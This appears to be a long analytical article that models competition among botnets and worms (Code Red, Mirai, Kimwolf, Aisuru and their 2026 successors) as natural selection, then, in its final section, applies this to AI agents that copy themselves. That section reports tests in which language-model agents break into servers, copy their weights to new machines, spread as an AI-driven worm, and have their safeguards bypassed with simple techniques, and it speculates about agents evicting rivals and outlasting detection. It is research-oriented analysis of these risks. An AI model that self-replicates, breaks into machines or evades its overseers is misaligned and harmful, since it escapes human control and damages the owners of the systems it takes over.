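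Mozi's developers had solved the same problem by having bots pass orders to one another, which was slow. Kimwolf's operators kept the speed of a central server and made only its address hard to suppress. These changes protected the operators' control over devices Kimwolf already had, but would not have helped it enter a device or remove a rival.

### The takedown of 19 March 2026

The next action targeted four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had infected more than three million devices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* describes a court-authorised operation against their command servers on 19 March, while Canada and Germany acted against people who ran the botnets. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf.

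Nokia's *Breaking a botnet DDoS "Enigma" code* describes how each botnet got into devices, and FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) gives the authorities' counts of the attack commands each had issued:

| Botnet | Usual way in | Attack commands |
|---|---|---:|
| Aisuru | Known flaws in routers and video recorders | More than 200,000 |
| JackSkid | Common passwords on devices open to remote logins | More than 90,000 |
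| Kimwolf | TV boxes reached through proxy networks | More than 25,000 |
| Mossad | The same maintenance tool on TV boxes | More than 1,000 |

Kimwolf had the most devices of the four botnets but issued far fewer commands than Aisuru or JackSkid, so the number of commands a botnet issues is a poor guide to its size.

These botnets may not have been rivals. Meyer concludes that Aisuru, Kimwolf and JackSkid were one operation with several programs. Nokia found the same unusual modification of an encryption method in several of the botnets, along with shared password lists and an identical sequence of 15 port numbers. Shared code alone is weak evidence, because programmers copy from one another, as the Mirai variants of 2018 showed. Meyer also reports shared signing certificates and servers in the same places, which are harder to explain by copying. If he is right, Kimwolf rose over Aisuru partly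 because the operators switched to a better program, and a selection coefficient for the two would measure the operators' choices as well as the programs' ability to spread.

### More than twenty successors

Nokia helped with the takedown and published the most detailed account of what followed. It also sells protection against these attacks, so it has some interest in describing the problem as growing. In June 2026 it reported that Kimwolf was no longer active and had split into more than 20 botnets that competed for the same devices. Typical attacks had shrunk from hundreds of thousands of devices to between 20,000 and 30,000, but there were at least as many of them, up to 10,000 a day.

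Mirai had fragmented in a similar way in 2016, when many operators began running the published code. In Kimwolf's case the method of entry had become public, and some of the newcomers wrote their own programs to exploit it.

Competition for these devices started before the takedown. On 18 March, the day before it, Nokia reported a new Mirai variant on tens of thousands of Android TV boxes. The variant removed competing malware and installed an app to stay on the device. It was probably Katana, which Nokia says had more than 30,000 bots. Two more botnets, CECbot and Drifter, followed by the end of March, and a single Drifter attack came from 80,000 devices. Meyer calls this a "land rush". Katana's operators can't have been responding to the takedown, and a program that Nokia first described the day after the takedown was probably also in development before it.

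Some of the newcomers had extensive code for keeping the devices they infected. Nokia found that Datasurge, a Mirai variant from around mid-2026, had more code for finding and stopping other programs than for attacks. It watched for new files and locked folders against changes. These defences would also have blocked its own updates, so the operator could switch them off briefly to install one. Another variant, kbotne, also had a removal routine, but it recognised little except kbotne's own files.

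The number of devices that changed hands this way is unknown. Nokia's account of fierce competition is plausible, since several programs could enter the same boxes and some were built to evict the others. But Nokia infers smaller botnets from smaller attacks, and an operator doesn't have to use every bot in each attack. Twenty botnets with 30,000 devices each would have only 600,000 in total, far fewer than the 8 or 9 million devices Nokia saw attacking each day. Either some botnets used only a small share of their devices in a typical attack, or many of the attacks came from elsewhere, such as from people who rented access to devices as proxies without infecting them.

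### Aisuru after the takedown

Aisuru survived the takedown. Censys looked up its command servers in ThreatFox, a public database to which researchers submit suspicious addresses. Only 9% of the listed servers were still active after the takedown, but within four months the total number of known servers had more than doubled from its pre-takedown level. Censys warns that these figures indicate only the direction of change. Contributors make mistakes and look harder for some botnets than others, so a rise in reported servers doesn't necessarily mean that Aisuru had more of them.

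The warning matters because Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?*, based on continuous tracking from February to June 2026, describes the opposite. It reports that the takedown cut Aisuru's daily attack volume by about 66%, and that its operators then ran a smaller, more consolidated set of servers.

Both could be right if the operators had started replacing servers more often. A botnet that keeps five servers and replaces them all every month will have used 20 after four months, so a list that records every server would keep growing while the botnet stayed the same size. Bitsight's measurement is closer to what Aisuru could do, though attack volume also depends on how many customers pay for attacks.

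Aisuru's operators also began to infect devices through Android Debug Bridge and install proxy software on them, so after the takedown Aisuru was competing for the kind of host that Kimwolf had opened up. JackSkid's operator was still active in July, when Nokia found that the program now included code for relaying other people's traffic.

Censys also counted the devices on which the maintenance tool was visible from the internet. The count fell by more than 500 just after the takedown, but by the summer it was nearly back to its level of a year earlier. It is weak evidence about Kimwolf's hosts, because most of them were behind home routers, where such a scan couldn't detect them.

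### August to December 2026

New botnets kept appearing through the rest of the year. In August, *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) described one built to rent out its victims' connections, as Kimwolf and Aisuru had done. In early autumn, Nokia found Ourobot, which stored a backup server address on Ethereum. Kimwolf had used the same defence against losing its servers, and it had become easy enough for small operators to use.

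In September, *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that attacks had become fewer but more intense. Law enforcement had reduced their number, while very large botnets and hijacked cloud servers had made the remaining attacks stronger. The fragmentation that Nokia saw in June may have ended, but this doesn't show that one botnet again controlled the TV boxes, because a few powerful servers can also produce a large attack.

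The old kind of competition also continued. IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a botnet that guesses weak passwords and exploits a fibre-optic router flaw from 2018. FlyLegit stops competing programs and survives restarts. In early September it had about 2,015 active bots in mainland China, and up to 427 came online in a single day. Its operators had used 40 command servers since the previous December, replacing about five a month, so it is another example of a small botnet with a long list of servers.

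### Freed hosts, new hosts and better counting

Nokia reports that the number of devices taking part in attacks on a given day rose from about 1 million to 8 or 9 million over roughly a year, to June 2026. The takedown came in the last few months of that period, though news reports that it failed often rely on this increase. Censys's wording could suggest that the increase happened as Kimwolf broke up, but Nokia doesn't say that.

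Devices freed by takedowns can explain why the total recovered after March, but not why it rose far beyond the earlier level, because a TV box that passes from Kimwolf to Katana is still only one attacking device. The locations also suggest that many of the hosts weren't taken over from earlier botnets, since a box that changes botnets stays in the same country. Nokia reports that American homes' share of residential proxy traffic dropped sharply and stayed low, while Brazil made up for much of the lost attack traffic.

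Some of the Brazilian boxes could have been old Kimwolf hosts under someone else's control rather than new infections, though, since Synthient had already listed Brazil among Kimwolf's main countries. Nokia also links the American decline to Google's January disruption of IPIDEA, one of the proxy networks that Kimwolf exploited.

New hosts are the most likely explanation for most of the rise. Kimwolf alone added about three million, and Nokia estimates that 100 to 200 million devices could be open to the same kind of attack. The supply keeps growing because proxy companies earn money from each extra connection. Nokia attributes much of the demand to AI companies that collect data from websites through home internet addresses, and puts the market at $2 to $3 billion a year, up from less than $100 million five years earlier. Malware authors also found more ways in. The TerraBot botnet, for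 example, could exploit boxes that other botnets had been unable to infect because the maintenance tool required authorisation.

Part of the rise comes from a change in what Nokia counted. In Meyer's slides from the spring, the starting figure of 1 million, for the first half of 2025, is labeled as "enterprise" bots, mainly routers and cameras. The spring figure of 5 million also includes residential proxies. A later version of the talk, *The $30 attack box* (Meyer, 2026), gives the rise as 1 million to 8 million without this distinction.

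The change probably has a modest effect. Nokia says hundreds of thousands of home devices were already taking part in attacks shortly before June 2025. Adding them would raise the starting figure to between 1 and 2 million, so the total would still have grown at least fourfold.

A harder problem is that Nokia can count only the devices that attack, so its total omits infected devices that receive no orders. On 7 May a Latin American internet provider began blocking traffic to command servers, and the attack traffic leaving its network fell at once by about a terabit per second, although its customers' devices were still infected. The count can also rise without any new infections when a botnet breaks up. This would happen if Kimwolf's operators had left many boxes idle on an ordinary day and twenty new operators then used them constantly.

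## How fast variants replaced one another, and which traits won

Some variants overtook their rivals within hours, and others never did. The table lists the main contests from 2001 to 2026 and gives the selection coefficient, s, only where the two sides' numbers are comparable.

| Contest | Trait that differed | Time taken | Source of the hosts gained | Quality of the count | s per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
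| Corrected Code Red and the first version, 2001 | Properly random targets | Hours | Unclaimed | Good (hourly scans) | About 41 |
| Code Red II and Code Red, 2001 | More scanning, nearby targets | Unclear | Probably recaptured | Poor (depends on location) | – |
| Welchia and Blaster, 2003 | Removal and patching | Never finished | Displaced and unclaimed | No count of takeovers | – |
| NetSky, Bagle and Mydoom, 2004 | Ways of getting emails opened | Months | Unclear | Reports, not computers | – |
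| Mirai and Bashlite, 2016 | Faster scanner, more passwords | Unclear | Unclear | No shares | – |
| Later Mirai botnets and the original, 2016 | Perhaps only the operators | About two weeks | Probably recaptured | One provider's records | – |
| Mirai's router-flaw strain and older botnets, 2016 | New flaw | Days | Mostly unclaimed | Good total, no shares | – |
| MASUTA and other variants in Vietnam, 2018 | One extra password | One day | Probably unclaimed | Good | About 1.45 |
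| Mozi and Hajime, 2022 to 2023 | Persistence, different flaws | No replacement in eight months | Few possible takeovers | Good | – |
| Mozi's five versions, 2025 | Unknown | Little change in seven months | Unclear | Fair | Close to 0 |
| Cloud miners, 2018 to 2026 | Lists of rivals to stop | Unclear | Unclear | Attempts, not servers | – |
| Aisuru and RapperBot, 2025 | Operators still at large | At most 40 days | Recaptured | One engineer's estimate | – |
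| Kimwolf and Aisuru, 2025 | Access through proxy networks | Weeks | Mostly unclaimed | Fair totals, mixed methods | – |
| Kimwolf's successors, 2026 | Removal and locking in some | Months | Probably recaptured | Inferred from attacks | – |

The Code Red and MASUTA figures were both calculated as if their rivals' numbers stayed steady. In most of the other contests, at least one side has no usable count. Kimwolf and Aisuru each have several published totals, but different companies produced them with different methods, so a ratio of one botnet's total to the other's would mean little.

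If the natural logarithm of a variant's ratio to the others rises by a constant s per day, the variant takes 9.2/s days to go from 1% to 99% of infections, because the logarithm has to rise by 9.2. The corrected Code Red would have needed about five and a half hours at its early rate, and MASUTA about six days. A Mozi version whose ratio to the others doubled every seven months would need seven and a half years.

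Code Red's s is 28 times MASUTA's, mostly because Code Red reproduced much faster. At first, each server infected with Code Red infected another about every 33 minutes. If MASUTA's infections lasted twelve hours, the average for routers in 2018, each had to cause a new infection about every seven hours to produce the growth in Vietnam. Multiplying s by these generation times gives about 0.9 for Code Red and 0.4 for MASUTA, so their advantages per generation were similar, unless a loader caused most of MASUTA's jump.

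### When one infection excludes another

Prakash, Beutel and colleagues proved in *Winner Takes All* (2012) that two mutually exclusive infections cannot both last. In their model, each host is either open to infection or has one of the two infections. A host with one infection can't catch the other, and it becomes open to both again as soon as the infection is removed. All hosts respond to the two infections in the same way, and the network connecting them has no isolated parts.

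An infection's strength is its spreading rate divided by its cleaning rate, multiplied by a number that depends on how well connected the network is. In a well-mixed population, where an infected host can reach every other host equally easily, strength equals R0. When two infections compete, the stronger one survives if its strength is above 1, and the weaker one dies out even if it could have lasted indefinitely alone.

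The weaker infection dies out because the stronger one leaves it too few susceptible hosts. In a well-mixed population, an infection with an R0 of 2 spreads until only half of the hosts are susceptible. An infection with an R0 of 1.5 needs two thirds of them susceptible just to replace the infections it loses, so it shrinks. The proof shows that there are only three states in which neither infection grows or shrinks, one with no infections and two with a single survivor, and that only the state with the stronger infection alone is stable. The same argument works for any connected network, with matrices in place of the two numbers.

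Simulations gave the same result on a map of 3,995 linked internet networks and on a model of contacts among about 1.6 million people in Portland, Oregon. The real-world examples were web searches for competing products such as Facebook and Myspace, so they don't test the result on malware.

### Fast growth and final victory

A variant can spread faster at first and still lose. Suppose each infection with variant A would infect 0.6 hosts a day if all the others were open, and restarts or owners clean A's infections at a rate of 0.3 a day. Variant B spreads at 1.2 a day, but its infections end at a rate of 0.8, perhaps because it often crashes its hosts. R0 is then 2 for A and 1.5 for B. If a and b are the fractions of hosts with each variant, and e is the fraction still open,

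da/dt = a(0.6e − 0.3)

db/dt = b(1.2e − 0.8)

When almost every host is open, B grows at 0.4 a day and A at 0.3, so s is 0.1 a day in B's favour. But B depends more on open hosts, because it has to replace its infections more often. At any open fraction e, B's advantage is 0.6e − 0.5, which reaches zero when a sixth of the hosts are infected. Above that level of infection, A gains share. Once A has reached its usual level, with half of the hosts open, B's numbers halve every three and a half days.

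The variant that was ahead early in this outbreak did not win. Most of the fast gains in the table come from that early stage, when hosts were plentiful, so they are weak evidence of which variant would have won a longer contest.

A could also take a long time to win. If B was already at its usual level when A appeared in one of every thousand infections, A would need about two months to reach half of all infections. In 2016, by comparison, one Mirai botnet replaced another as the leader within a few weeks.

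### Taking a rival's hosts and sharing them

So far B can enter only open hosts. If it can also enter hosts that have A, delete A and stay, takeovers happen at a rate of k × a × b, where k measures how readily B takes A's hosts.

When A is at its usual level, half of the hosts are open and A has the other half. A few B infections then grow at a rate of

1.2 × 0.5 + k × 0.5 − 0.8

which is positive only if k is above 0.4. B spreads among open hosts at 1.2, so it has to enter A's hosts at least a third as easily as open ones. In the opposite situation, where B is established and A is rare, two thirds of the hosts are open and A grows at a rate of

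0.6 × 2/3 − 0.3 − k/3

which is positive only if k is below 0.3.

A therefore wins if k is below 0.3, and B wins if k is above 0.4. Between those values, neither variant can spread while the other is established, so whichever became established first keeps the hosts. A head start could decide the outcome permanently, even between variants with quite different designs.

Variants can also share a host. Beutel and colleagues (2012), in *Interacting viruses in networks*, asked when two infections can both survive if exclusion is only partial. Their model includes a factor ε, which measures how easily a host with one infection catches the other, compared with an open host. At 0 the infections exclude each other completely, and at 1 they don't interfere at all. Prakash (2012), in *Understanding and Managing Propagation on Large Networks*, gives the result for a well-mixed population. If both infections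 have an R0 above 1, both survive when ε is greater than

(R1 − R2) / (R2(R1 − 1))

where R1 is the larger R0 and R2 the smaller. For variants A and B, the threshold is one third.

B also needed to enter A's hosts at least a third as easily as open ones to take them over. The two thresholds are the same because B's early spread depends on how many hosts it can enter, whether or not it then deletes A. Deleting A reduces A's numbers but doesn't help B get in. It can still be worthwhile, because it gives B's operator the whole processor or connection and stops A from deleting B later.

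Closely matched variants can coexist with very little sharing of devices. With R0 values of 2 and 1.9, the threshold for ε, which measures how easily a second infection gets in, falls to about 5%. In 2018, nearly 9% of infected devices had several Mirai variants at once. That figure doesn't measure ε, but it suggests that sharing could have kept some slightly weaker variants going.

### Speed, removal and persistence in the recorded contests

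No study in the table measured R0 and k for two competing variants, so nobody can check these thresholds directly. The cases can still show whether the winners had the traits that should help a variant win, according to the models.

Faster-spreading variants won when hosts were plentiful, as the corrected Code Red shows most clearly. Mirai's router-flaw strain and Kimwolf also grew quickly among hosts that nobody held, but they succeeded by infecting devices that other botnets couldn't reach. In the model, this amounts to giving one variant its own supply of open hosts. MASUTA's extra password probably had the same effect.

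Persistence should matter more once hosts are scarce, because longer infections raise R0 even when scanning is no faster. The evidence fits this but isn't decisive. In one network in 2018, MIORI's infections lasted more than three times as long as MASUTA's, and MIORI was the much larger botnet overall. But the two tried different passwords, so MIORI may have had more devices to infect. Comparing Mozi with Hajime is also inconclusive, because they mostly infected different devices.

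Removing rivals has the weakest record of success relative to the attention it gets. Welchia should have been a strong competitor, since Blaster left open the flaw that both worms used. In the model, k was high until Welchia's end date, then fell to zero. Blaster was still infecting new computers later that year. MASUTA and SORA, which may have been the best variants at excluding rivals in 2018, both stayed small.

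One reason is that most Mirai variants blocked the main way in, which kept k close to zero. Miners may have had more chances to remove rivals, because early intruders left at least one server vulnerable to React2Shell for days. If removing rivals has decided any contest, it was probably one between miners, but nobody has published counts of the servers each miner held.

Code Red II fits none of these categories well. If its restart also ended its own infection, in the model this would be a takeover followed by a very high cleaning rate. Such a variant can suppress a rival only by constantly reinfecting servers.

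### Why rivals rarely disappeared

None of these contests clearly ended with one variant driving another extinct. Code Red II and Welchia vanished, but their creators had set end dates for them. Prakash and colleagues say that a weaker competitor can survive if it has a niche where it does better, if parts of the network are only weakly connected, or if the two are almost equally strong. In the last two cases, the weaker competitor may only be taking longer to die out.

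Malware often occupied a niche, such as MikroTik routers for Hajime and mobile routers in Japan for AKUMA. Weak connections between devices mattered more for Kimwolf, whose TV boxes were mostly behind home routers, than for Mirai, whose bots scanned almost the whole internet.

Mirai botnets ran versions of the same code and copied one another's passwords, so they were nearly equal in strength, which probably explains why so many coexisted. Suppose two variants have R0 values of 2 and 1.9 and infections that last twelve hours. Once the stronger one has settled at its usual level, s is only 0.1 a day. At that rate, its share of infections would take three months to rise from 1% to 99%, and by then someone would probably have released a new version or shut down a command server.

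Even a larger advantage didn't always spread through the population. The original Mirai scanner sends a tenth of its probes to a second port, which has less than a twentieth as many devices as the first. A bot that dropped this port should find about 10% more devices. If infections last twelve hours, its s would be about 0.2 a day, enough to go from 1% to 99% of the population in six or seven weeks. In early 2018, more than a year after Mirai's code became public, Griffioen found that only 7,484 MIRAI hosts (12%) and 4,558 JOSHO hosts (19%) had dropped the port.

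Some of the edited versions may have been new, and hosts that sent too few packets couldn't be classified. But if loaders were reinfecting most devices from saved lists, better scanning would have helped the edited versions very little. Counting the hosts that had dropped the port in each of the six weeks could help show whether scanning mattered, because the number should have risen quickly if it did.

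Loaders can also keep a losing variant from dying out. *Domination-time dynamics in susceptible-infected-susceptible virus competition on networks* (van de Bovenkamp, Kuipers and Van Mieghem, 2014) describes simulations of two competing infections in which the last host of each could never be cured, so neither could disappear. Two identical infections took turns holding more hosts. A moderately weaker infection could also take the lead, but only for short periods.

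An operator who keeps reinstalling a nearly extinct variant has the same effect as that rule, and so does someone who releases an old worm again, as happened with Code Red II. The alternation is less relevant to the large botnets because it depends on chance, and most of the simulated networks had no more than about a thousand hosts. In a population of tens of thousands, chance alone would take far longer to reverse the lead, so it can't easily explain why the leading Mirai botnet changed in two weeks.

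Variants can also replace each other with little competition. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, compares 25 years of malware to plant communities replacing one another as conditions change. Smith attributes the changes to antivirus software and outside disturbances as well as competition. Aisuru's gain from RapperBot, for example, followed a police search. In a table of winners and losers, such a change can look as if the winner's traits caused it.

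### Botnets that never made the news

The contests in the table aren't a fair sample. Journalists and security companies write about botnets that grow quickly or launch record attacks, and about operators who insult their rivals. A variant that infects 300 cameras and dies out usually goes unreported, even if it has the same removal routine as a famous one.

Reports that cover only successful variants would overstate how well a typical variant did, and might credit the variants' success to traits that the unsuccessful ones shared. Griffioen's study of Mirai variants in early 2018 is the best check on this, because it recorded every variant that reached its honeypots. Only ten of the 39 variants had more than 2,000 hosts over the study's six weeks.

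Choosing a variant to report because it grew the most also inflates s. If 39 equally good variants rose and fell in number at random, one of them would still grow the most on any given day, and its s for that day would be clearly positive. MASUTA's day in Vietnam stands out partly for this reason, although a sudden fourfold increase after the addition of a new password is unlikely to be chance.

Surveys of malware can have the same bias. In *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants*, Famera, Hilger and colleagues (2025) chose four prominent descendants of Mirai, which they call Satori, Mukashi, Moobot and Sonic. They report that Satori infected 280,000 devices within twelve hours. That would be one of the fastest outbreaks on record, but they don't describe how the devices were counted or what was on them before. They also write that Mukashi made more than 100 million storage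 devices vulnerable, but this is their figure for how many such devices were in use, not how many were infected.

Contests without a winner are probably the most underreported, because takeovers make better news. Researchers who had set out to track both Mozi and Hajime, regardless of how the two interacted, found that the botnets rarely met over eight months.

### Where the new traits came from

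Programmers wrote nearly all the traits that distinguished the competitors in the table. In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, Iliopoulos and colleagues examined what malware would need in order to evolve useful functions without programmers.

Random changes rarely improve a program because they usually break it. With the instruction set of ordinary PCs, random changes are harmless in only a fraction of a percent of a program's code. In laboratory systems built to study evolution, programs evolve best when 10% to 40% of mutations are harmless, because a lineage can then collect several changes before one is useful.

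Some variants arose by accident. Damage to the CIH virus produced a copy that could still spread but that most scanners missed. A fault in Microsoft Word created thousands of variants of viruses written as macros, small programs stored inside documents. Many still worked because the original virus instructed Word to continue after an error. Viruses also sometimes infected worms, and the combination could evade security software that would have recognised the worm alone.

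Iliopoulos and colleagues suggested that malware could evolve new functions by taking working pieces of code from other programs, since these are less likely than random changes to break the malware. They knew of no malware that had done this successfully. They also expected such evolution to be fast. Bacteria in one experiment took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to use a new food source, and the researchers thought computer viruses could go through that many within weeks.

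Four weeks looks optimistic for 31,500 generations, given the measured generation times, because each generation could last only 77 seconds. A worm can reproduce that quickly at the start of an outbreak, but not after it has run out of hosts. Once a botnet's size is steady, a generation lasts about as long as an infection. Mirai infections on routers lasted twelve hours, and at that rate 31,500 generations would take 43 years. A high mutation rate and a large population could reduce the number of generations needed, but would not shorten each one.

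Programmers can add a new function in an afternoon. According to Famera and colleagues, the four Mirai descendants they studied kept much of Mirai's code and its way of spreading, and together used more than 15 known flaws discovered from 2014 to 2021. That is a lot of useful variation in a few years, and it's hard to see how copying errors could have produced any of it.

### Family trees with many parents

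Researchers can reconstruct some of this history by comparing programs' code, much as biologists compare genes. In *On the Evolution of Malware Species*, Vlachos, Ilioudis and Papanikolaou found that malware formed clusters descended from common ancestors, even as the number of new types kept growing. This pattern would be expected if most malware writers modify existing programs instead of writing new ones.

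*The Tangled Genealogy of IoT Malware* (Cozzi et al., 2020) compared more than 93,000 samples of malware for connected devices, collected over three and a half years, and used similarities in their code to trace how families and variants were related. Malware authors had reused so much code that these relationships were hard to untangle. Mozi, for example, has mixed ancestry.

These genealogies don't show which variants won hosts, though. A branch may have a thousand samples because one author kept changing the code to avoid detection, and a branch with a single sample could have infected 100,000 devices.

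### Whether designed changes count as selection

Selection can occur among programs written by people, but human authorship makes it easy to confuse with other changes. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary theory, divides the change in the average value of a trait in a population into two parts. One is selection, which occurs when some individuals leave more copies than others because of the trait. The other comes from individuals or their copies acquiring the trait in some other way.

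Suppose 100 of a botnet's 1,000 bots can infect a certain router, and a week later 400 of 1,000 can. If the original 100 spread to 400 hosts while the others shrank from 900 to 600, that is selection, and s is about 0.26 a day. If 300 of the other bots instead downloaded an update that let them infect the router, the formula gives the same s, although no version spread better than another.

Both kinds of change appear in the record. Hajime's existing bots got the MikroTik exploit through an update, while the botnet's growth over the following day came from new infections. MASUTA's author also designed a change, by adding a password. But if bots found the Vietnamese recorders themselves, MASUTA's share rose through ordinary selection, because the version with the password infected more devices than versions without it.

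Loaders make the distinction less clear. If an operator installs a new program on devices from a saved list, the program's share rises because the operator preferred it. This resembles a farmer choosing which seed to plant, which biologists count as artificial selection. A botnet operator may prefer a program that earns more or is easier to control, even if it spreads poorly. If the same people ran both Aisuru and Kimwolf, such a preference may partly explain Kimwolf's rise over Aisuru.

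A practical test is whether a variant would have kept gaining if its operator had done nothing more. The corrected Code Red passes because it needed no guidance after its release. It is unclear whether Aisuru's recapture of RapperBot's devices passes, because Aisuru's operators were active throughout.

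## Where capable AI agents would differ

In the contests from 2001 to 2026, people wrote the competing programs and often ran the servers that installed them. An AI agent, a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out long tasks, might do both jobs itself. Copying an agent can mean copying up to three things: the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the harness (the program that connects the model to its tools), and the text files that hold its instructions and notes.

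### Self-copying in tests

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) tests the steps of replication separately, from obtaining money and computing power to installing a model on another machine and keeping it running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. It also cites the institute's finding that measured replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. An agent can do well on each step and still be unlikely to complete them all. If it must complete ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, it gets through all of them only 35% of the time.

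Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole sequence. Their first study, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), reported success in more than half of attempts with two models, though a critique, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, pointed out statistical gaps. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues then gave 32 agents ten attempts each to set up a running copy of themselves on another machine, and eleven succeeded. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion, but with only ten attempts, a measured 10% is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 2% to 40%. The researchers had given the agents access to the target machine, so the agents didn't have to break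 in.

Air and colleagues' agents had to break into a server before copying themselves to it, by finding a flaw in a website and using it to obtain the server's login details. Qwen3.6-27B, a model anyone can download, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse the task. In another test, it copied itself across three further machines in different countries, with no human help after the first instruction. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes a copy, while a server infected with Code Red initially infected another every 33 minutes. But each target had one easy flaw and no defences, and the researchers had told the agent where to find it.

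*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the largest contained outbreak. The researchers released an AI-driven worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 servers, Windows machines and small connected devices, all with common security weaknesses. After a week the worm had copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. The longest line of descent averaged 5.1 generations, so a generation took up to 33 hours.

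*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), published by Anthropic in October, warned that small models might be months away from spreading across cheap devices such as TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman tested this on eight cloud machines imitating Android devices. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, reached all eight in four of five trials. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records objections, including one from Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, who wrote that the experiments involved no hacking and no self-replication.

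Kurtzer was right that there was no hacking, since the imitation devices had an open port that required no login. Zhou and Freeman say this makes their result an upper bound. The result is still plausible, because Kimwolf spread to millions of real TV boxes with the same weakness.

The objection about self-replication is stronger. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate in Air and colleagues' tests, 81%, but it installed a Qwen model because it had no access to its own weights. A Claude agent whose "offspring" run on Qwen doesn't meet Lewontin's condition that offspring resemble their parents. The Qwen chain and Guan and colleagues' worm do meet it.

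### Fewer and more valuable hosts

Mirai could run on a camera, but Qwen3.6-27B needed an A100, a data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Air and colleagues expect finding vulnerable servers with such chips to be the main obstacle outside tests, because few servers on the internet have them.

With so few hosts, agents would soon run out of unclaimed ones. In the two-infection model, lasting longer on each host starts to matter more than spreading quickly at that point. These servers also resemble the ones that mining crews fight over, because two agents on the same server would have to split a chip that each could use in full. Removing rivals would therefore benefit agents more than it benefited Mirai's operators.

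Owners of expensive chips have more reason to monitor them than owners of cameras do. An agent also has to move a lot of data, about 119 gigabytes for the largest model that Air and colleagues copied. But a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Unless companies detect intrusions on these servers much faster, an agent could make many copies before losing its first host.

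Copies of Guan and colleagues' worm on weaker machines without a suitable chip sent their queries to infected servers that had one. Losing such a server could disable every copy that relied on it, unless those copies could switch to another server.

Zhou and Freeman ran a model with 26 billion parameters without such chips by splitting it across 15 Android TV boxes. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly one word every three or four seconds. If making a copy takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning and commands, it would take about three days at that speed. They expect the number of such replicators to double in days.

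The boxes would also depend on one another, because each would run part of the model. If infections lasted twelve hours on average, as they did on routers in 2018, a group of 15 would lose a member about every 48 minutes and have to stop until another box took over the missing part. Surviving restarts would matter far more than it did for Mirai, and a rival could stop the whole group by removing the program from one box.

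How quickly one variant replaced another would depend heavily on the hardware. A population that doubles every three days grows at 0.23 a day. A variant that grew 50% faster would have a selection coefficient of about 0.12 a day and would take around 80 days to go from 1% to 99% of the population. If agents on data-centre chips each made a copy every 54 minutes, a variant with the same relative advantage would make the same shift in about 17 hours, as long as there were enough open hosts.

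Some agents need neither kind of hardware. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2026, considers agents that use a commercial model over the internet. Such an agent only has to copy the text files that make it distinctive, about 50 kilobytes, because the harness is free to download. Uploading the files takes about a second, and almost any server can run the agent. These agents would compete for access to the model, which a provider can withdraw.

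### New traits without a programmer

Mozi can't acquire an exploit for a new router unless somebody writes one. Guan and colleagues' worm devised its attacks as it spread, and it used published descriptions to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training data ended. Hajime's author, by comparison, added an exploit for a fibre-optic router ten days after the router's flaws became public.

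The ability to build working exploits without human help is no longer limited to a few companies. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, can do this. In their simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

Agents that invent attacks faster won't necessarily undergo faster selection. MASUTA grew quickly in Vietnam because no other variant was trying the same password. Two agents that run the same model and read the same security notices would probably find such an opening at about the same time, so neither would gain much share from it. A new attack would therefore give an agent a shorter advantage than a new exploit gave a botnet.

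Differences between models would last longer. An agent with a better model could be first to exploit one flaw after another, and these small leads would add up. But if that model is public, rivals can switch to it. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from its own machine. An agent could fetch a newer model the same way. If all agents did this, the population would improve without selection, as Hajime did when its bots downloaded an update.

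An agent can easily rewrite its own instructions or tools. Retraining its weights takes much more computing power, and Air and colleagues didn't test it.

Malware that calls a language model already exists in a simple form. In November 2025, Google's threat researchers described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code and tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared folders. Google saw no evidence that it could yet break into a victim's network. The rewriting was meant to hide the program from antivirus software, as was most automatic variation in earlier malware. People have made more use of language models to write ordinary malware, such as the React2Shell miner that Darktrace found in February 2026.

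### Identical weights and changing notes

Copied weights are normally identical, so an agent's descendants would start with the same abilities, but their notes would differ because each copy could add what it had learned. Botnets have nothing quite like these notes, since a new Mirai bot doesn't inherit the operator's list of devices.

Zhou and Freeman tested whether AI agents do better with notes inherited from earlier agents. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese press account, reports that they had a small model set up another model on unfamiliar hardware, then passed its notes on errors and attempted fixes to a fresh agent. The first generation succeeded 45% of the time, and later ones 61% to 84%. The small model's weights stayed the same across all six generations. Passing on notes in this way is the inheritance of acquired traits, which the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed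 for living things but which mostly doesn't happen in them.

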